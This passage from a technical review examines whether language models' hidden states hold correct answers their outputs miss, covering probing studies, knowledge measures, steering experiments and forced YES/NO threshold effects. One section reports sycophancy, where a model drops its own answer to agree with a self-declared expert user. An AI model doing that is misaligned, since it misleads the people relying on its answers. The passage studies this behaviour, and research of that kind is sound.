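| Mistral, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, Math | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama, Winobias | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama, Math | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

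The signal is already strong at the end of the question, before the model generates anything. Orgad and colleagues interpret this early signal as information about the model's general ability to answer the question. The signal weakens as the reply begins, peaks at the exact answer, and rises again, less strongly, towards the end of the reply. It is usually clearest in the model's middle or later layers.

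On TriviaQA, the probe at the exact answer does about as well as the best output score for the base models. For base Mistral, the probe scores 0.84 and the best output score is 0.85. For base Llama, both are 0.82. For the tuned Mistral, the probe still scores 0.85, but the output score is only 0.75. Tuning may have weakened the link between output probabilities and correctness without removing the signal from the hidden states. This comparison is rough because the base and tuned versions receive different prompts and give different answers. Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one kind of task usually works poorly on another, which limits how general the signal can be.

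### Choosing among thirty answers

To see whether the probe could also find the right answer, which is harder than detecting an error, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. In one pattern, the model gives the correct answer at least half the time, and in another it gives the same wrong answer at least half the time. For example, when asked which Welsh town became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, the tuned Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once. Other patterns include two answers given about equally often, more than ten different answers, and refusals. Together, the patterns cover 96% of the tuned Mistral's errors on TriviaQA.

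The hidden states behind a single greedy answer partly reveal whether a question produces many different answers or one persistent wrong answer. Across the four models, probes recognised questions with many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. They were much worse at recognising questions with one persistent wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67.

The researchers then had the probe that detects errors score all 30 answers and took the one with the highest score. These are the percentages of correct answers for the tuned Mistral on TriviaQA:

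| Pattern over 30 attempts | Greedy answer | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63 | 67 | 71 |
| Mostly correct, with some errors | 88 | 99 | 89 |
| Mostly one wrong answer, correct at least once | 11 | 0 | 53 |
| Two competing answers | 32 | 50 | 78 |
| More than ten answers, correct at least once | 23 | 38 | 56 |

For the question about Wales, the probe chose Blaenavon. On questions where the model mostly gave one wrong answer, the probe was right about half the time, compared with 15% for choosing one of the model's attempts at random. The most frequent answer always scores zero on these questions because it is wrong. Avoiding answers the model repeats would also score well here, but it would fail on questions the model mostly gets right. On those, the probe's choice was correct 89% of the time.

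The overall gain is smaller than these rows suggest, because most questions fall into other patterns. The gain also varies between models and datasets. Using the probe instead of greedy decoding raised the tuned Mistral's accuracy from 55% to 70% on Math, but only from 77% to 79% on Winobias. On TriviaQA, the base Mistral did slightly worse with the probe (62%) than with greedy decoding (63%).

Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode which answer is correct and still consistently generate a wrong one. Their results from using a probe to select among answers support this for some questions. But they trained the probe on a mixture of questions, and a model's correct answers come mostly from questions about well-known facts. Such a probe could learn to tell questions about well-known facts from questions about obscure ones, which is of little use for ranking several answers to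 the same question.

### Defining and measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues designed *Inside-Out* to avoid this problem. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by comparing possible answers to one question. Some method gives each answer a score, and the researchers form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. The degree of knowledge is then

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

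Several answers can be correct because the same fact allows different wordings. Suppose the candidates for the city where Marwick died are these:

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | Yes | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Bergen, Norway | Yes | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Vienna | No | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Salzburg | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Oslo | No | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. Output probability ranks "Bergen" above Salzburg and Oslo but below Vienna, and ranks "Bergen, Norway" below all three, so *K* = 2/6, or about 0.33. The probe score also ranks "Bergen" above Salzburg and Oslo but below Vienna, and ranks "Bergen, Norway" above all three, so *K* = 5/6, or about 0.83. A stricter measure, *K*\*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. It is 0 for both methods here because both rank Vienna above "Bergen".

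To establish hidden knowledge, an internal score such as the probe's must have a higher average *K* than every external score (one based only on output probabilities) over a whole set of facts, not just on one such question. The difference must also be statistically significant. *K* depends only on how a score orders answers to the same question, so improving the score's calibration without changing that order leaves *K* the same. The calibration effect that Liu and colleagues described therefore can't by itself create a gap in *K*.

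The study tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. Each question asks for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, and has a single answer that is hard to guess. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another language model grade them. For 64% of questions, none of the sampled answers was correct, so the researchers added the correct one from the database.

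The internal score came from a linear probe trained on questions that the model answered correctly by greedy decoding. The researchers paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the same model had produced under more random sampling, so the probe had to learn to distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same question. The external scores were the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model labels the answer correct when prompted to judge it.

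In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe gave a higher *K* than any external score. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to an increase from 0.50 to 0.70. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the model's own verdict on a proposed answer. Llama's gap was small because these verdicts were good, since its probabilities of generating the right answers were much further behind the probe. Asking a model to check a proposed answer therefore reveals some of the knowledge that seems hidden when it answers a question.

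Gekhman and colleagues give the example of the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. With two correct and four incorrect candidates, *K* was 3/8 by output probability, 5/8 by the model's own verdicts and 8/8 by the probe.

The probe's scores were nevertheless low: 0.465 for "Volvo Buses", 0.080 for "Volvo" and 0.065 for "BMW Group". If these scores are read as probabilities with a cut-off of 0.5, the probe rejects every candidate, including the correct ones. A perfect *K* means only that the hidden states contain enough information to rank the answers, not that they clearly mark the right one as correct.

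The definition also requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, which no experiment can fully show. Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores, with one wording of each question. The probe learned from labelled examples while the external scores did not, the same imbalance that Liu and colleagues noted. A better prompt for checking answers, or a classifier trained on output probabilities, might narrow the gap between the internal and external scores.

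### Correct answers that the model almost never generates

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in the sample. The share is still 7.2% when counting only questions where no correct wording appeared in the sample and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

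Luck is an unlikely explanation. Judging from the researchers' count of graded answers, the models produced roughly 200 different wrong names per question about a spouse, so a random ranking would seldom put the right name first. A subtler problem is that the correct answer comes from a database, while the wrong answers come from the model. Some of the wrong answers may be garbled or invented names, so a probe could rank a real name higher without any information about the marriage. Adding the names of other people's spouses to the candidates would test this.

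This hidden knowledge is hard to exploit. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Gemma, which had the largest gap in *K*, gained only one percentage point. Adding the database answer to the candidates raised the average to 32.0%. At least one sampled answer was correct for 44.3% of questions, so the probe also missed many correct answers that the models had generated.

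These results don't yet show where the error arises, because the probe reads the hidden state after the model has been given a candidate answer. To score "Bergen", the researchers give the model the question followed by "Bergen" and take the state it computes from both. A model answering the question has only the question to work from, and its state may contain nothing that favours Bergen until someone supplies the name. If so, the error is a failure of recall. Similarly, the models that Calderon and colleagues tested could pick answers from a list when they failed to produce them unaided.

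The same problem affects the signal that Orgad and colleagues found at the exact answer. The model computes the state at "Caerleon" only after it has output "Caerleon", too late to change that word. The state at the end of the question comes before the answer, but the probe there predicts only whether the model will be right, not what the right answer is. To show that a model had "Blaenavon" available and chose "Caerleon" anyway, researchers would have to find "Blaenavon" in the states from which it began its answer.

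## Whether such a signal tracks truth and affects the answer

A signal that appears before the answer begins may not track truth. It might only reflect how familiar the subject is to the model, which predicts many of the model's errors. A probe might also rely on quirks in its training questions and fail on others. Even if the probe does detect truth, the model may not use that information when it answers.

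### Recall without truth

Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether what it recalls is true. They gave the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates, such as "The name of the father of … is". Llama completed 3,506 of them correctly.

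To sort the 8,787 errors, the researchers blocked attention from the person's name and measured the change in the next-token probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities before and after blocking, and *M* is their average, then

*JS* = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

where the sums run over all tokens. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if *P* and *Q* have no tokens in common. Suppose a model is choosing between two cities for Barack Obama's birthplace, and blocking his name lowers the probability of Chicago from 80% to 10%. The divergence is about 0.40. For an unknown person, blocking the name might lower the probability of Portland only from 30% to 25%, a divergence of about 0.002.

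An error counts as "associated" if its divergence is above the average for the model's correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. By this rule, 1,406 of Llama's errors (16%) were associated. In the researchers' example, the link between Obama and Chicago also produces an answer that they count as correct, that he studied there. (In fact, he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and worked in Chicago.)

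Cheang and colleagues then tested how well five detectors separate each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
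| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views, which require no access to the model, detect unassociated errors almost as well as the best probe. Much of a probe's success on these errors could therefore come from familiarity with the subject. Associated errors mostly concern well-known people, making up 14% of Llama's answers about the most-viewed group and 1% about the least-viewed.

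The researchers also trained the models to refuse questions they would get wrong. Llama refused 82% of new questions of the same type after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on associated errors. The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish the two.

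Associated errors are the clearest case of a fault in the representation. The state from which the model begins its answer favours "Chicago" because the parameters link that city to the name, just as they would link a correct city. A better rule for choosing among tokens, or a greater readiness to abstain, would therefore have little information to use. However, Cheang and colleagues did not test whether the correct answer could also be decoded from these states, so some associated errors could still come from selecting the wrong answer.

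The sorting rule makes the division between associated and unassociated errors look sharper than it is. Some correct answers depend on the name less than the average correct answer does, and an error that depends on it just as little can still count as unassociated. The rule also guarantees that associated errors resemble correct answers in how much they depend on the name. As independent evidence that the two share a mechanism, the researchers report that corrupting the hidden states at the name affects both in similar ways. But those states can influence the last token only through attention, so this largely repeats the original test. The detection results are stronger evidence, because the sorting rule would not prevent a probe that detected truth from working.

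In defence of truth probes, an AUROC of 0.69 is low but clearly above chance. Cheang and colleagues read the last token's state only at the final layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer tokens, usually in middle or later layers. When the model mostly repeated one wrong answer, Orgad and colleagues' probe still selected the right one about half the time, which the subject's familiarity can't explain. But nobody has sorted those errors by how strongly they depend on the subject's name, so the result doesn't show that a probe can identify the right answer despite a strong false association.

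### From one task to another

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, partly because the researchers counted a reversed signal as a success. But a score based on the logits of the answer's tokens, which needs no training, usually did as well or better. The probes outperformed that score mainly when the training and test datasets required the same skill, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. The researchers concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

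*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three other models, where the signal transfers among sets of factual questions but transfers little between different tasks. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) examines individual units whose activity correlates with errors. These units detect errors with an AUROC of 0.783 within a subject area, but only 0.563 in a new one.

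Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, blamed such failures on narrow training data. They first trained a probe for Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It correctly classified 82% of new TruthfulQA answers but only 54% of answers from eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on three kinds of task absent from the training data. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model whether each answer was correct. Training on ten examples from each dataset worked nearly as well as training on 800, so the variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

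The improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the models detect their own mistakes, because the false answers were mostly wrong options from multiple-choice questions or texts written by GPT models, not the tested model's errors. A probe could have learned something about how GPT models write plausible falsehoods, which would also help on the test data.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, distinguish the truth of a statement that a model reads from the correctness of an answer that it generates. They studied the former and found that a probe can score very well while detecting something other than truth. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" separates true from false sentences of this form almost perfectly, even when the sentences are new. On sentences with "not", its AUROC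 is close to 0, meaning it ranks nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. A signal that the city and the country belong together would produce this pattern, since Paris and France also belong together in the false sentence "The city of Paris is not in France". Probes from the middle layers handle both forms but still fail when judging a statement requires several steps of counting or arithmetic.

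Some results are more favourable. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports strong generalisation and finds that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated. In *CrossHallu* (2026), transfer between English and Arabic worked for some models, such as Phi4-mini.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two sets of findings. They argue that a model has some truth directions that apply broadly and others that apply to only one kind of statement, and that a probe usually picks up a mixture of the two. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five types of statement (definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgments) worked well on the other four.

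They also dispute the inference from perpendicular directions to separate notions of truth. The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. It gives equal weight to every number in the hidden state, including thousands that hardly vary from one text to another. Ying and colleagues instead use

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* · *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

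where *a* and *b* are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much the numbers vary and how far they vary together. Suppose *a* = (1, 3) and *b* = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they seem almost opposed. But if the first number has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01 and the two are uncorrelated, the adjusted similarity is over 0.99, and the probes will rank nearly every text in the same order. Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary measure 56%.

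The probes for the five types of statement nevertheless failed on sycophancy, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. The researchers first recorded the 70B model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a profile in which the user claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. The probes barely detected the cases where the model switched (AUROC about 0.55). They transferred better in base models, which suggests that later training moved the representation of sycophantic answers away from that of other falsehoods.

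A probe trained on all the datasets together, including the sycophantic answers, worked on all of them. This is weaker evidence for a single general signal than transfer to unseen data, because a weighted sum can combine several local signals. The probe could also detect that the model is giving way to the user without detecting that its answer is false. An ordinary truth probe mostly misses sycophantic answers, where the model first gives one answer and then changes it. For locating errors, this failure matters more than the success on other data.

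### Reading a signal and using it

Researchers can check whether a probe has merely memorised its examples by giving it a control task. They train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states, but with arbitrary labels. They might, for instance, toss a coin for each composer and apply the result to every question about that composer. If the probe gets 92% right with the real labels and 90% with the arbitrary ones, its success is weak evidence about what the model represents. A control task doesn't rule out that the probe is detecting a genuine feature that correlates with truth, such as familiarity.

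A probe's success in detecting errors also does not show that the signal it detects helped produce the answer. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), probes on one model's hidden states could detect errors in answers from another model, even one from a different family. Using the states of the model that gave the answer helped, but the size of the detecting model seemed to matter more. *Grounding Probes* (2026) likewise reports that detecting claims that a source text does not support does not require the hidden states of the model that wrote them. The states of a model that only reads an answer cannot have caused it. Such a probe may work because the question and answer together contain enough information to expose the error.

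To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers change the signal and see what happens to the answer. They usually add a multiple of some direction *v* to a hidden state *h* while the model is answering:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A signal in the final hidden state can be easy to read and still have no effect on the answer. The margin between "Bergen" and "Vienna" is *h* · *d*, where *d* = *u*(Bergen) − *u*(Vienna). Adding α*v* to *h* changes the margin by α(*v* · *d*), which is zero for every α if *v* and *d* are perpendicular. For example, if *d* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1), a probe could separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly using the second coordinate of *h*, while the model chose between the cities using only the first. The effect of adding a signal at an earlier layer is harder to predict, because later layers can turn one signal into another.

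Steering a model in this way has had mixed results. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which pushing hidden states along a truth direction made a model's answers more honest. Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one kind of statement increased the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but steering along the general direction made performance slightly worse. The model may therefore not use the general direction, even though it best fits the idea of a universal truth signal.

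### A clinical test of detection and correction

Basu and colleagues compared detection and correction on the same task. They wrote or collected 400 short patient cases, and physicians judged that 144 of them contained a hazard that required action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote advice on each case, and a keyword search found warnings in its advice for 65 of the 144 hazardous cases (45.1%). A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

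The researchers then tried to correct the models' failures to catch hazards. One method used Steerling-8B, another model whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts that a researcher can strengthen or weaken. For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of many features, and strengthened the 20 features most associated with hazards. They also shifted Qwen's hidden states at two layers towards the average state for hazards the model had caught.

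| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
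| Qwen: push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Suppressing hazard concepts worked no better than suppressing random ones, and weak pushes to Qwen's hidden states had no overall effect. Raising hazard features had no effect either. The researchers attribute this to later layers compensating for the change, but raising random features also had no effect, so the intervention may have been too weak. The strongest push at layer 23 worked best but left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. The same test is also needed on harmless cases, because the counts cover only real hazards and a push that made the model issue more warnings about everything would look just as successful.

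Basu and colleagues describe a 53-point gap between what Qwen's hidden states encode and what it does. They calculate it by subtracting the percentage of hazards the model flagged from the probe's AUROC, but these are different quantities. A fairer comparison is accuracy over all 400 cases, which was about 96% for the probe and 70% for the model's advice. Part of the remaining difference comes from the keyword search used to identify flagged hazards, which missed warnings such as advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, the share of hazards counted as flagged rose from 45.1% to 72.9%.

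The probe's AUROC may also reflect little medical understanding. It was already 0.96 at the first layer measured, which suggests that much of the signal came from the cases' vocabulary. Moreover, a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient messages. A probe that could tell only a case's source would get an AUROC of about 0.83. The study shows how hard it is to correct errors by steering, but it does not show that Qwen represented nearly every hazard as a hazard.

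### A signal that doesn't predict the wrong answer

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* tested whether a model can detect an error in its context and still fail to correct for it. Jyotin Goel, Ipshita Bandyopadhyay and Justin Shenk gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some problems, they replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong value, such as one ten times too large. In all five model settings, a linear probe separated the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. When they left one of five types of error out of the probe's training data, the probe still detected that type with an AUROC above 0.91, so it had not just learned what particular mistakes look like.

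The same probe could not predict whether the corruption would lead to a wrong final answer. A failure here means that a model solved the clean version but got the corrupted one wrong. The probe's AUROC for predicting these failures was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance. The instruction-tuned models never hedged their answers, even though the corruption was clearly detectable in their hidden states.

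This is good evidence that detecting a fault in the context is different from predicting its consequences. The hidden states may still contain signs of the coming failure, because the researchers trained the probe to detect corruption, not failure. If the probe gives nearly every corrupted problem a high score, its scores can do little to distinguish the failures from the rest. There were probably also few failures to predict. The models solved at most 31% of the clean problems, and the reported percentages fit a test of about 86 problems per model, so at most about 27 per model could have gone from right to wrong.

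Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger corrections. In one version, the model regenerated the corrupted step. The probe then flagged 32–39% of cases, down from 96–100%, but accuracy did not rise correspondingly. The researchers conclude that the signal is not necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers, and claim only that it can be decoded. However, the corruption had lowered the instruction-tuned models' accuracy by only four to eight percentage points, so removing it could not have raised their accuracy much. Another version sampled several continuations and kept the one with the lowest probe score. On Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected four wrong answers without making any correct answers wrong.

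### What it takes to locate an error

Suppose a model says that Ilse Marwick died in Vienna, and researchers claim that it represented the correct city, Bergen, but selected the wrong one. To support this claim, they must first show that the hidden states from which the model begins its answer favour Bergen over Vienna. They must also test their probe on errors that stem from strong associations and on correct answers about equally familiar people, because otherwise the probe may be detecting familiarity. If the probe works only on one kind of question or one source of text, the claim is limited to those cases.

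The researchers must then test whether strengthening the signal for Bergen changes the answer from Vienna to Bergen more often than a random change of the same size does. The intervention should also leave correct answers about other composers unchanged, since one that makes the model name Bergen for every composer would also correct this error. If the probe passes every other test but the intervention has no effect, the information was present, but there is no evidence that the model's choice depended on it. The intervention might also have missed the place where the model uses the information, or had the wrong strength.

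Showing that an error arises in the representation is harder, because a probe that detects nothing may have been applied to the wrong layer or token, or designed for the wrong kind of pattern. The evidence is stronger when several probes fail on one group of errors but succeed on another from the same model, as happened with the associated and unassociated errors. Even then, the researchers would need to test for both the correct answer and a sign that the model's answer is wrong.

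## How a correct internal verdict can end in a wrong answer

A model can give a wrong answer even when its final hidden state separates right answers from wrong ones, because its output depends on only part of what that state contains. The step from hidden state to output is easiest to study when there are only two possible replies. Villuri and colleagues gave small language models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked them to answer YES if the conclusion followed logically and NO if it didn't.

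Thirty patterns of proof, each written out for 20 topics, gave 600 valid conclusions. Each conclusion had an invalid counterpart that differed by a single change in meaning. Most of these changes reversed a statement with a word like "not". Others swapped two items, such as the names of an application and a module in a claim about both.

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 items and so got exactly half of them right. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on proof patterns absent from the probe's training data. The difference between the model's YES and NO logits, which can be computed without training a probe, had an AUROC of 0.887.

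### Why a forced answer is the sign of the margin

If the program may choose only between YES and NO, it takes the token with the higher logit. With logits computed as *h* · *u*(*v*) from the final hidden state *h*, the model answers YES exactly when

*m* = *h* · *u*(YES) − *h* · *u*(NO) = *h* · [*u*(YES) − *u*(NO)] > 0

Softmax over the two tokens turns this margin into a probability σ(*m*) for YES. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses this probability as a baseline for probes on medical questions.

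The model therefore reduces thousands of numbers to one, the margin, and then reduces the margin to its sign. Neither step can add information about whether the conclusion is valid, but both can lose it. Villuri and colleagues use this to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than chance:

| Failure | Probe's AUROC | Margin's AUROC | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
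| Shifted threshold | High | High | Moving the cut-off |
| Misaligned readout | High | About 0.5 | Using the hidden states directly |
| Nothing computed | Low | Low | Neither |

The name of the last failure slightly overstates the evidence, because a linear probe can miss a verdict that is there.

### Raising accuracy from 50% to 81% with one number

Qwen3-0.6B mostly has a shifted threshold. Its margins are higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but all are positive. Their average, the threshold offset, is 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

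Villuri and colleagues replaced the cut-off of zero with one fitted on 29 patterns of proof and tested on the thirtieth. The best cut-off was about 2.93, so a conclusion with a margin of 3.4 still gets a YES, but one with a margin of 2.5 now gets a NO. The new cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%.

Signal detection theory explains why the gain stops there. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for a judge's sensitivity *d*′ and criterion *c*:

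*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of valid conclusions that get a YES, *F* is the share of invalid ones that do, and *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Qwen's *H* and *F* are both 1, for which *z* is infinite, so its answers can't be used to measure its sensitivity. The margins can be used instead, and they give a *d*′ of 1.72, meaning that the average valid and invalid conclusions lie 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off lies halfway between them and classifies about 81% of conclusions correctly. No cut-off can remove the remaining errors, because the groups overlap.

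The researchers got the same 81.0% without labels by setting the cut-off at the median margin. This works because they knew half the conclusions were valid, which a user would not normally know. The best cut-off also depends on the wording of the question. Using one wording's cut-off for another gave 77–83% accuracy when the two wordings had similar offsets, but only 63–75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

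Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect as fitting a cut-off. The offset fell from +4.64σ to +0.01σ and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The margin's AUROC barely changed (0.880 before and 0.893 after), so the examples mainly stopped the model from favouring YES. When the model instead generated up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, accuracy reached 90.2%. No cut-off on the original margins could reach that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added computation.

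### Other prompts and larger models

Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording of the question, the names of the two replies and their order, across five models from three families. In 90 combinations where the replies had meaningful names, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93) and was close to chance beyond about two standard deviations. This is partly arithmetic, because margins that all lie on one side of zero give chance accuracy on a balanced test. The more informative result is that the margin's AUROC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did, so changing the prompt mostly moved the threshold rather than changing the ranking.

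The offset isn't always toward YES. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared yes–no questions with neutral versions whose replies were labelled A and B. In English, the yes–no wording increased the number of replies equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203% across five models.

In another 30 combinations, the replies were arbitrary letters, such as B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, meaning it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above nearly every valid one. The verdict was available but attached to the wrong letter, so moving the cut-off left accuracy at about 50%. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) likewise splits multiple-choice answering into choosing an option and then binding that choice to a letter.

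The next table shows how the results on the logic task change with size:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin's AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 4B and 8B models have no threshold problem on this task. The 8B model does worse in free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contain neither YES nor NO, and the researchers scored these as wrong. The probe is still slightly more accurate than the 4B model. It gives the right verdict on 52 of the 82 items the model gets wrong, but it makes about 60 errors overall, so it must also get about 30 items wrong that the model gets right.

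Threshold shifts also occur in much larger models on other tasks. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether a human or an AI had written short German chat messages. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14% of its own messages as AI-generated, yet its confidence ratings separated AI from human messages with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini's AUROC was 0.20 to 0.34, which is worse than chance. Laubrock points out that a shifted threshold cannot explain this result, because moving the threshold doesn't change how the messages are ranked.

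### Validity or plausibility

A model could separate many of the valid and invalid conclusions without any logic, because reversing a sensible statement often makes it implausible. To test for this, Villuri and colleagues retrained the probe without the premises. Its AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, still well above chance. Without premises, the probe scored 0.933 on negated conclusions but 0.592 on conclusions in which two items had swapped roles. With premises, it scored 0.915 on the swapped conclusions. The hidden states therefore contain a verdict on whether a conclusion follows from the premises, but much of the overall signal reflects plausibility. The researchers report this control only for the probe, so the margin may depend even more on plausibility.

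A second task removes this shortcut. An ant moves around a grid, and the model must classify a proposed final position as correct or incorrect. Each false position is the true end of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone does not reveal the answer. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, neither the margin (0.538) nor the probe (0.581) was much better than chance. For paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

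Villuri and colleagues take the result on long paths as a sign that their method doesn't find hidden verdicts where none exist. The results on short paths support their main conclusion less well. The margin captured 83% of the probe's improvement over chance on the logic task (0.387 of 0.464), but only 43% on short mazes (0.087 of 0.204), where plausibility is no help. Most of the detectable verdict on short mazes was therefore missing from the margin. A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fits the threshold account better. Its margin reached 0.799 on the maze task, and a fitted cut-off raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

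### When the text of an answer reveals the error

The wording of an answer can reveal whether it is right when a model writes the answer itself, but not when the model can only reply YES or NO. Villuri and colleagues also had models write out the conclusions of the proofs, which two other language models graded. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted the 4B model's strict grades with an AUROC of 0.947. Probes on its hidden states reached only 0.818, and adding them to the text features didn't improve the prediction. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognise from the text alone.

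The share of answers counted as correct also depended on the grading method, at 15.7% under keyword overlap and 5.5% under strict grading. Keyword overlap is a property of the text, so a probe that detects wording will seem to detect correctness. The researchers conclude only that the usual experiment can't establish what the hidden states contain, not that the states are empty.

Some popular benchmarks have a more basic flaw. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 ways of detecting hallucinations on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer. On one of these, HaluEval, a score that only compares the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a language model. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports 0.997 for probes on HaluEval's questions, but this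 result is therefore weak evidence of internal knowledge.

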